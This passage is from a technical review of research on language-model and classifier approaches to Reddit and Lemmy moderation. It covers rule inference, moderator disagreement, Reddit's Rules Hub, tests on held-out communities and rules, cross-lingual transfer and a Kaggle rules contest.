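A model can also infer rules from earlier decisions. In *CHAIRO*, Mou and Wu (2026) did this with a moderation dataset covering politics, pornography, violence, gambling and bias. For each labelled text, they retrieved similar texts with known labels and had a language model explain the decision by analogy. They trained Qwen3-8B on these explanations so that it learned to produce analogous cases itself. A larger model, QwQ-32B, then formulated a rule from each text and its analogies. Finally, Mou and Wu trained Qwen3-8B again on the rules, analogies and reasoning together.

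| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without rules | 83.9 |
| Fine-tuned with rules written from a single text | 84.7 |
| Similar cases retrieved and rules written in separate steps | 86.9 |
| Full system without the second round of training | 88.0 |
| Full system | 89.2 |

Mou and Wu's results suggest that similar cases matter more than explicit rules, although they credit the rules with the 5.3-point gain over fine-tuning without them. Rules written from a single text add only 0.8 points. The second round of training, which introduces the rules, adds 1.2 points, and most of the improvement comes before it, when the model has learned only to reason by analogy.

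Some of the rules also judge a single text rather than set a general standard. In one example, a user claims that discriminating against people with low exam scores is not discrimination. The resulting "rule" is that this example indirectly discriminates against a group, which a moderator could not add to a community's list.

Mou and Wu also tested the system on a second dataset, Aegis, where its F1 for hate was 81.5, compared with 74.7 for fine-tuning alone. Neither test compared communities with different standards, so they do not show that the method can capture such differences. The method would still address a weakness of written rules, because past decisions can reflect standards nobody has written down.

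### Why written rules do not predict every removal

Many rules leave the decisive judgement to the reader. "Be civil" does not specify where rudeness begins, and applying "no low-effort comments" requires knowing how much effort is normal. In *PluRule*, GPT-5.2 had every rule and the thread, yet it was least accurate on rules about relevance and low effort, where the wording reveals least about the local standard.

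Communities also write rules for reasons other than enforcement. Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* that rules signal appropriate behaviour to members and can become the subject of disputes over values. Newcomers may learn what a community values from a rule even if moderators never remove anything under it. Park and colleagues found that moderators do not enforce most rules, and that how much they enforce civility rules varies widely between subreddits. A model that applied every rule literally would therefore flag many comments that moderators accept.

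Moderators also enforce unwritten standards, such as the limits on topics and language that Kim and colleagues found. A model cannot learn these from the rule text.

Other removals have little to do with what the comment says. Almost 40% of comments in the moderation logs behind *The Gray Area* are there because moderators put the entire thread under review. AutoModerator removed one comment because "entrenched" contains "tren", a string on a list meant to catch discussion of transgender topics. A model given the community's rules could not anticipate this mistake. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the logs have a reason that the researchers could interpret.

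### How often moderators disagree

*The Gray Area* counts a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it. Its figure of one in seven is a share of moderation actions, 578,251 of 4.27 million, and not of comments. Each disputed comment has at least two actions, so at most 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or 8%, were disputed.

This rate doesn't measure how often two moderators would disagree if both judged every comment, because most comments are never reviewed a second time and those that are aren't a random sample. The 24 subreddits are also unusual, because they chose to publish their logs and most of them discuss politics or other controversial subjects.

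In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore a comment that the bot had removed. But the researchers also report that cases involving only humans account for 54% of the disputed actions. Both figures can be true only if disputes between humans average at least 27 actions each, which seems implausible, so the true share of human disagreement is uncertain. When one human moderator overruled another, the one who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average.

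The researchers then gave six language models the subreddit's name, description and rules along with a comment, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove it. The sample was balanced between final approvals and removals. These are the macro F1 scores of four of the models:

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, bot involved | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
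| Llama 70B | 61 | 59 | 51 | 51 |
| Qwen 32B | 58 | 56 | 51 | 52 |
| Gemini Flash | 60 | 60 | 47 | 46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 56 | 39 | 42 |

On comments that divided human moderators, no model did clearly better than guessing, which scores about 50. The best score was only 61 even when moderators agreed, so disagreement explains only part of the models' difficulty. The prompts contained no thread history, and some labels may have been impossible to predict from the comment and the rules because they came from keyword filters or from decisions about whole threads.

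Disagreement limits how accurate a classifier can be, whatever input it receives. If 8% of comments are disputed and each is equally likely to be decided either way, a perfect classifier would be right about 96% of the time. The real limit is probably lower, because some undisputed decisions would have gone the other way under a different moderator. Current models given a community's rules are still far below that limit.

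To support the claim that disputed comments are inherently harder, the researchers measured how much the text helps a RoBERTa model predict the outcome. The measure is log₂ p(outcome | text) − log₂ p(outcome), so a negative value means that the text lowered the probability the model gave to the correct outcome. The value was −2.9 for one comment that moderators disputed and finally removed, "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". If approvals and removals were equally common, this means RoBERTa gave removal a probability of about 7%.

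Comments that humans disagreed about were harder for RoBERTa to predict than comments they agreed on, but better systems might still be able to judge them. RoBERTa received neither the thread nor the rules, and the measure of difficulty depends on the model used. The remark about the experiment, for example, might have been an obvious violation to someone who knew what it was replying to. Undisputed comments handled by a bot were also about as hard to predict as the ones humans disagreed about.

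Llama 70B's agreement with human moderators on disputed comments also varied by subreddit, even with the rules in the prompt. Its chance of agreeing with a moderator was about 46% in subreddits one standard deviation below the average and 60% in those one standard deviation above, after the researchers controlled for topic, text difficulty and the moderator's experience.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit is testing Rules Hub, a tool that uses a large language model to apply rules that moderators write in ordinary language, in live communities. According to the company's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, moderators choose which rules to enforce automatically and whether a violation sends the content to their queue, filters it or removes it. They can preview the results before activating a rule and inspect logs afterwards. About 700 communities had tried it by August 2026.

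The known inputs to Rules Hub are the rule and the post or comment. Android Authority says the system is meant to understand context, whereas AutoModerator usually looks for words and patterns. In its description, Reddit does not say whether this context includes the parent comment or the thread, and it gives no accuracy figures. Rules Hub will take over only AutoModerator's enforcement functions, according to The Next Web (2026), and Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

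Letting moderators choose which rules to automate could prevent many false alarms. At the false-alarm rate of 3% per rule assumed above, automating two rules instead of eight would reduce the share of acceptable comments flagged from 22% to 6%. For example, moderators could automate a ban on shop links and keep judging relevance themselves.

Moderators can also test a rule on older posts to see whether its wording matches their past decisions. If the model would have removed many posts that they left up, they can keep enforcing the rule by hand or write an unwritten exception into it. A clearer rule would help members too, but Neumann and colleagues fear that moderators might reword a rule just to get the right output from the model.

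## Accuracy in communities and under rules not seen in training

A moderation tool that Reddit offers to every subreddit has to classify comments from communities that contributed nothing to its training data. Most of the trained classifiers described so far were tested under easier conditions. Park and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, split NormVio at random, using 80% of the comments for training and 10% for testing. Almost every subreddit in the test set is therefore also in the training set. Even if a subreddit has only five comments in the dataset and one of them is in the test set, the chance that none of the other four is in the training set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

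A random split overstates how much the subreddit's name helps, because a classifier can use the name to recall facts about the subreddit that it memorised in training. The NormVio harassment classifier apparently learned that r/classicwow's moderators cite a civility rule when they remove insults, which it could not have learned about a subreddit it had never seen. Rule text can have the same effect. The r/halo rule "keep it halo", quoted in *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023), identifies its subreddit as clearly as the name does. Memorising thread history helps less in NormVio, because removed comments and their unremoved counterparts come from the same post, and applying the moderators' decision on one to the other gives the wrong answer.

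### Four scores to test a gain

A held-out community test keeps all comments from certain communities out of training and tests only on those comments. A held-out rule test does the same with a rule or a type of rule. Either test measures accuracy in a new setting, but showing whether the benefit of context carries over requires four scores, with and without context in both familiar and new settings.

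Suppose adding the subreddit's name raises a model's score from 75 to 80 in communities seen in training, and the model with the name scores 73 in new ones. If the model without the name also scores 73 in the new communities, the name doesn't help there. If it scores 68, the name still adds five points, and the scores are lower because the new communities are harder.

No study below reports all four scores for a trained model. The closest substitute is Kachwala and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2, which was not trained on moderators' decisions from any of the 1,989 subreddits. Thread history still added 2.3 points, so its small benefit does not seem to depend on having learned from the same community.

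### Four subreddits left out of NormVio

He et al. removed one large subreddit at a time from NormVio, trained on the rest, and tested on the removed one. The table gives micro F1 and its variation between training runs.

| Held-out subreddit | CPL-NoViD's prompt | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| r/CanadaPolitics | 73.9 ± 2.3 | 71.4 ± 7.2 |
| r/LabourUK | 65.7 ± 6.7 | 59.1 ± 4.5 |
| r/classicwow | 82.6 ± 2.4 | 85.3 ± 1.7 |
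| r/Games | 79.1 ± 3.4 | 70.1 ± 2.0 |

The prompt did better than the recurrent model in three of the four subreddits and averaged 3.9 points higher across all four. With three runs per model, only the gap in r/Games is clearly larger than the variation between runs. He et al. suggest that the recurrent model did better in r/classicwow because discussion there keeps to one subject, but its 2.7-point lead could easily be due to chance.

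There are no scores for models trained on these subreddits, so it is unclear how much accuracy either design lost. Some results are also weak. If moderators in r/LabourUK left up the same share of comments as in NormVio overall, and micro F1 equals accuracy here, a detector that passed every comment would score about 61 there, above the recurrent model's score and less than five points below the prompt's.

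The tests are also easy, because each one removes only one subreddit from the training data. When He and colleagues tested on r/Games, the training data still included arguments between gamers from r/classicwow.

He and colleagues measured the benefit of history only on the random split. The held-out results compare two ways of encoding context, so they do not show whether history still helps in a new subreddit.

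### Nine rule types left out in turn

He and colleagues also left each of the nine rule types out of training in turn. The next table compares the resulting F1 scores with those of models trained on all types.

| Rule type | Prompt, trained on all types | Prompt, type left out | Change, prompt | Change, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 72.2 | 62.4 | −9.8 | −9.5 |
| Spam | 82.2 | 74.2 | −8.0 | −11.2 |
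| Off-topic | 78.6 | 72.4 | −6.2 | −7.8 |
| Incivility | 80.4 | 76.0 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Trolling | 77.5 | 74.0 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| Harassment | 80.4 | 77.3 | −3.1 | −4.2 |
| Meta-rules | 78.9 | 78.0 | −0.9 | +2.0 |
| Hate speech | 78.6 | 77.8 | −0.8 | −2.3 |
| Format | 77.3 | 77.5 | +0.2 | −2.4 |

The average loss is about four points for the prompt and five for the recurrent model. The loss is small for harassment and hate speech, probably because removals for incivility stay in the training data and contain similar insults. Spam, off-topic comments and content violations have no such close match in the training data. He and colleagues add that a content rule such as "no low-quality posts" depends on each subreddit's own standard. Neither explanation accounts for the results on format and meta-rules, which hardly changed.

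The loss was only four points, but when content, spam or incivility rules were left out of training, the prompt scored below He and colleagues' majority baseline for that type (66.5, 77.8 and 76.5). A model given the wording of an unfamiliar kind of rule can therefore do worse than one that always gives the same answer.

### New communities and rules on Lemmy

Samory and colleagues set aside 20 of their 413 Lemmy communities at random, and then 20 rules from the remaining communities. All models lost accuracy on both sets, but ModQ kept its lead. For new communities, ModQ-Select did best on incivility, off-topic comments, trolling and meta-rules, while ModQ-Extract often did best on format and spam. For new rules, ModQ's lead over the older models grew.

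In familiar Lemmy communities, ModQ-Select beat the nine NormVio classifiers by only about one point. Its larger lead on new rules makes sense because the NormVio classifiers use only the comment and the community's name, whereas ModQ can compare the comment with the wording of a new rule. This is the best available evidence that rule text loses less of its value in new settings than a community's name does. The evidence is indirect because the models also differ in what they learn to predict, and Samory and colleagues did not test ModQ without the rules.

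Samory and colleagues' held-out rules are also less novel than He and colleagues' held-out rule types. Samory and colleagues count the same wording in two communities as two rules, so a ban on spam in one community can be held out while a nearly identical ban from another stays in training. The community test is also small. At the dataset's average of 98 comments per community, 20 communities would supply about 2,000 comments, of which about 30 would have been removed for doxxing.

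### Borrowing another subreddit's model

*SLM-Mod* contains a harsher test, because each model was trained on a single subreddit. The researchers took 10,000 comments from each of 15 popular subreddits, aiming for equal numbers of removed and kept comments, and trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The input included the parent comment and the subreddit's rules. On new comments from their own subreddits, the Llama models averaged 72.5% accuracy, the Gemma models 77.2% and the Mistral models 77.9%. The researchers then tested each model on the other 14 subreddits.

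| Target subreddit | Its own Mistral model | Average of borrowed models | Best borrowed model | GPT-4o, no training on removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies | 83.2% | 68.6% | 80% | 79.8% |
| r/IAmA | 79.4% | 63.7% | 75% | 72.5% |
| r/askscience | 74.5% | 58% | 65% | 54.1% |

The models that transferred best were trained on r/changemyview, r/nba and r/movies, and they averaged only 64.6% to 67.8% accuracy on other subreddits. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 65.8% without learning from any subreddit's removals. On all three target subreddits in the table, the best model trained on another subreddit matched or beat GPT-4o, but the researchers could identify that model only by using the target's own labels, which a new subreddit does not have. The published precision and recall imply that about 60% of r/IAmA's test comments were kept, so approving every comment would have been nearly as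 accurate as the average for r/IAmA.

In these tests, the prompt still contained the rules of the subreddit the model was trained on, because the researchers assumed that the target subreddit's rules were unavailable. This assumption is strange because subreddits publish their rules. The results therefore don't show how much the target's own rules would have helped.

The researchers also tried to predict which model to borrow. For each target subreddit and type of model, they tested whether accuracy rose with the two subreddits' relative size, the similarity of their descriptions or the similarity of their rules. Only four of the 135 correlations were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance. Each test had just 14 borrowed models, so a correlation had to reach about 0.46 to be significant. But the correlations with rule similarity averaged only 0.11, so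 subreddits with similar rules evidently don't always make similar decisions.

A model trained on a subreddit's own history is not always the best one for that subreddit. In r/AskReddit, where people ask about almost anything, models from ten other subreddits beat the local Llama and Gemma models.

### Seven borrowed models voting together

MoMoE combines several models instead of choosing one. Goyal and colleagues tested its seven subreddit models on comments from 30 other subreddits, without identifying those subreddits to the system. The best version, a majority vote among Mistral models, had an F1 of 72. A single Mistral model trained on all seven source subreddits had 65.6, and GPT-4o had 52.1. Goyal and colleagues also trained five models on types of violation instead of subreddits, and the best combination of these had an F1 of 67.

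The paper calls these scores micro F1, but they match the precision and recall it reports only if they are F1 on the removed comments. By that measure, flagging every comment in a balanced test would score 66.7. The single Mistral model scores below that, and the violation-type models barely reach it.

Accuracy gives a different ranking. If half the comments are removals, accuracy is ½[1 + R(2P − 1)/P], where P is precision and R is recall. The table applies this formula to the average precision and recall that Goyal and colleagues report for two Llama versions of MoMoE and for the GPT models.

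| System | Precision | Recall | F1 on removals | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subreddit models | 63% | 73% | 68 | 65% |
| Violation-type models | 53% | 80% | 64 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 44% | 56 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 38% | 52 | 65% |

The subreddit models were about as accurate as the GPT models, but they caught more of the removed comments and wrongly flagged more comments that had not been removed. Which models are better depends on whether a moderator checks the flags.

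Goyal and colleagues describe the violation-type models as more consistent across communities. The Llama version's F1 ranged from 58 to 69, while the subreddit models ranged from 45 in r/hillaryclinton to 78 in r/Overwatch. But a model that flags nearly everything will score close to 66.7 in every balanced subreddit, so much of this consistency may come from over-flagging. The low score in r/hillaryclinton is probably because a subreddit for a candidate's supporters removes criticism that r/politics, one of the seven source subreddits, would allow.

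Topical resemblance was again a poor basis for weighting the subreddit models. When a classifier weighted them this way, a single model decided 73% of the cases. Spreading the weights more evenly raised the Mistral version's average F1 from 67 to 71.

Combining many models does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation*, Xin, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested a set of 97 classifiers, each trained on a different subreddit, on posts from 20 fashion and gaming subreddits. Accuracy was 50.0% on fashion and 50.8% on gaming, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. Unfamiliar communities are only one possible reason for this, because the posts dated from 2022 and Park, Seering and Bernstein had developed the classifiers to find comments that break widely shared norms.

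Xin and colleagues' own model, which uses rule text, reached 69% and 70% accuracy, but they tested it on random portions of the same 20 subreddits. It also could not have learned how those communities' rules differ, because the researchers condensed the rules of all ten subreddits in each domain into six or eight topics that are the same for every post. Each of the model's classifiers computes σ(W[post; topic] + b), and a topic that never changes only shifts the constant b. The researchers credit the rules with accuracy gains of 8 and 14.5 points, but most of this probably comes from another part of the design, such as the vote among classifiers.

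### From English to German, French and Spanish

Ye and colleagues changed both the community and the language between training and testing. They trained context-blind classifiers on 1.35 million comments from 48 English-language subreddits and tested them on eight subreddits in other languages. One classifier used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, and the other used an English encoder on test comments machine-translated into English.

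| Test comments | ROC AUC, multilingual encoder | ROC AUC, English encoder with translation |
|---|---|---|
| English, familiar subreddits | 66.8 | 67.4 |
| German, new subreddits | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| French, new subreddits | 64.3 | 71.6 |
| Spanish, new subreddits | 63.9 | 64.3 |

Scores in the new subreddits were about as high as in the familiar ones. The French results show no sign of a large drop, but they are imprecise, with a standard error of about three points, because moderators removed only around 115 of the French comments. A classifier that never receives the subreddit's name has fewer facts about particular subreddits to memorise, so its accuracy should drop less in new ones, but it also wasn't very accurate in the familiar ones.

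A general sense of which comments moderators dislike presumably carried over. Ye and colleagues doubt this would be enough in communities with unusual rules. For example, r/science requires research to be less than six months old, and r/bodyweightfitness bans medical advice, which is the purpose of r/askdocs.

They also tried training on groups of related subreddits. Adding r/islam to r/judaism raised one model's ROC AUC from 62 to 68, and adding r/lgbt to r/feminism raised it from 72 to 73. But the test comments changed along with the training comments, and adding r/anime to r/naruto lowered a second model's score from 64 to 31, which is far worse than guessing. These experiments are too unstable to show that training on related subreddits together improves detection.

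### What local examples add

A new community can supply a few decisions of its own even if it has no long record. The *SLM-Mod* researchers added two or four randomly chosen comments from the target subreddit, with the moderators' decisions, to the prompts of three large language models. They did this for the five subreddits where these models had done best. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Model | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
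|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.9% | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Command R+ | 68.3% | 73.1% | 72.7% |

The examples helped one model, hurt another and made almost no difference to the third. Four random comments are unlikely to include one that resembles the comment being classified. Mazzoni and Failla got better results with Jev when they chose similar comments as examples.

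In 2025, Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. According to THEJOAI's *Jigsaw*, entrants had to predict the probability that a moderated Reddit comment broke a given rule, using a program that ran for at most 12 hours without internet access. Each comment came with the subreddit's name, the rule and example comments. Because the rules were hypothetical, the contest tested whether a model could apply a stated rule, not whether it could predict how a particular subreddit's moderators enforce their own rules.

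Leading teams trained their models on the examples supplied with the test comments, which is a form of test-time training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) defines test-time training as temporarily updating a model's parameters during inference with a loss derived from the examples in its input. The 15th-place team describes its method in *Jigsaw Agile Community Rules 15th Solution + α* (hasibirok0, Kinosuke and kfsky, 2025). Its slides list the teams in 1st, 2nd, 7th, 8th, 9th and 18th place as users of Unsloth, a library that the 15th-place team recommends for test-time training. This second-hand evidence suggests that the practice was common near the top.

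These are some of the team's final scores, rescaled so that 100 is the maximum:

| Model | How it used the test file's examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E5-base | Comparison only, no training | 87.7 |
| ModernBERT-base | Training | 88.9 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Training, after synthetic examples | 90.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Training | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Training, with examples in the prompt | 91.4 |
| Combination of seven models | | 92.7 |

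Comparing a comment with the examples scored 87.7. The best single model trained on the examples scored 3.7 points higher, but it was also much larger. Generating thousands of synthetic comments for DeBERTa's first round of training added only 0.3 points. The team lists no version that received the rule without any examples, so how much the examples help in total is unknown.

The contest also gave entrants more labelled comments than a new community would have. If 1,000 test comments concern the same rule and each comes with four different labelled examples, a team can pool the examples to get 4,000 for that rule. A moderator who has just written a rule may have four. The high scores are therefore better evidence of what a model can learn from many past decisions than of what it can learn from a few.

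### Why accuracy falls, and which input could restore it

An unfamiliar community name is the simplest cause. The community's rules and description can replace some of what the model would otherwise have memorised, and ModQ's results on Lemmy support this. Names of related communities are less promising, since they did not help Kurrek and colleagues' classifier even in familiar subreddits, and in *SLM-Mod* similarity between subreddits did not predict which models transferred well. Developers could also hide the name in some training examples so that the model learns to work without it, much as ModQ trains on rule lists with a rule missing.

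Removal rates also differ between communities, from 0% to 21.7% in the subreddits Ye and colleagues studied. When Goyal and colleagues made removals 5% of the test comments in r/Overwatch, the Mistral version of MoMoE still ranked comments well, with a ROC AUC of 90, but its macro F1 was only 49, about what it would have scored by flagging nothing. By the base-rate formula, a model trained on balanced data should raise its threshold from 50% to 95% in such a community. This requires only the community's recent removal rate, which is available from its moderation log without any comment text. In r/hillaryclinton the ROC AUC was only 71, so a better threshold would have helped less there.

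Two communities can also enforce the same rule differently. Only their moderators' past decisions show how, so a useful input is a set of those decisions, preferably on comments similar to the one being judged. The mixed results with two to four random examples suggest that so few are not enough.

New topics and slang make comments harder to interpret. In r/changemyview, users award a "delta" to someone who has changed their mind, and moderators have removed comments such as "!delta rip". A model trained on another subreddit is likely to classify such a comment as harmless nonsense. The subreddit's description, which explains the custom, or its rule against misusing deltas could help. When an unfamiliar word comes from the topic being discussed, such as the name of a game character, the opening post and earlier comments are more likely to explain it.

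Communities also change over time, and none of these held-out community tests isolates the effect. *SLM-Mod* and MoMoE, for example, draw their training and test comments from the same nine months of 2016 and 2017. A test for drift would train on earlier comments and test on later ones from the same communities. Written rules probably change more slowly than topics. Ye and colleagues checked their subreddits' rules for seven and a half months and found that moderators edited fewer than 0.93% of them per week, often just to fix punctuation or capitalization. Giving a detector the current rules would cover the edits that matter, but to handle new topics and shifting standards it would also need recent moderation decisions, either in its input or through retraining.

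Accuracy can also change when a company updates its model. On the *SLM-Mod* comments, recall fell from 55.7% with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to 44.7% with the August version, although the subreddits, rules and prompt were the same. Additional context would not fix this. Moderators who use such a model through a company's service would have to recheck it on their own past decisions after each update, or use an open model that changes only when they choose.
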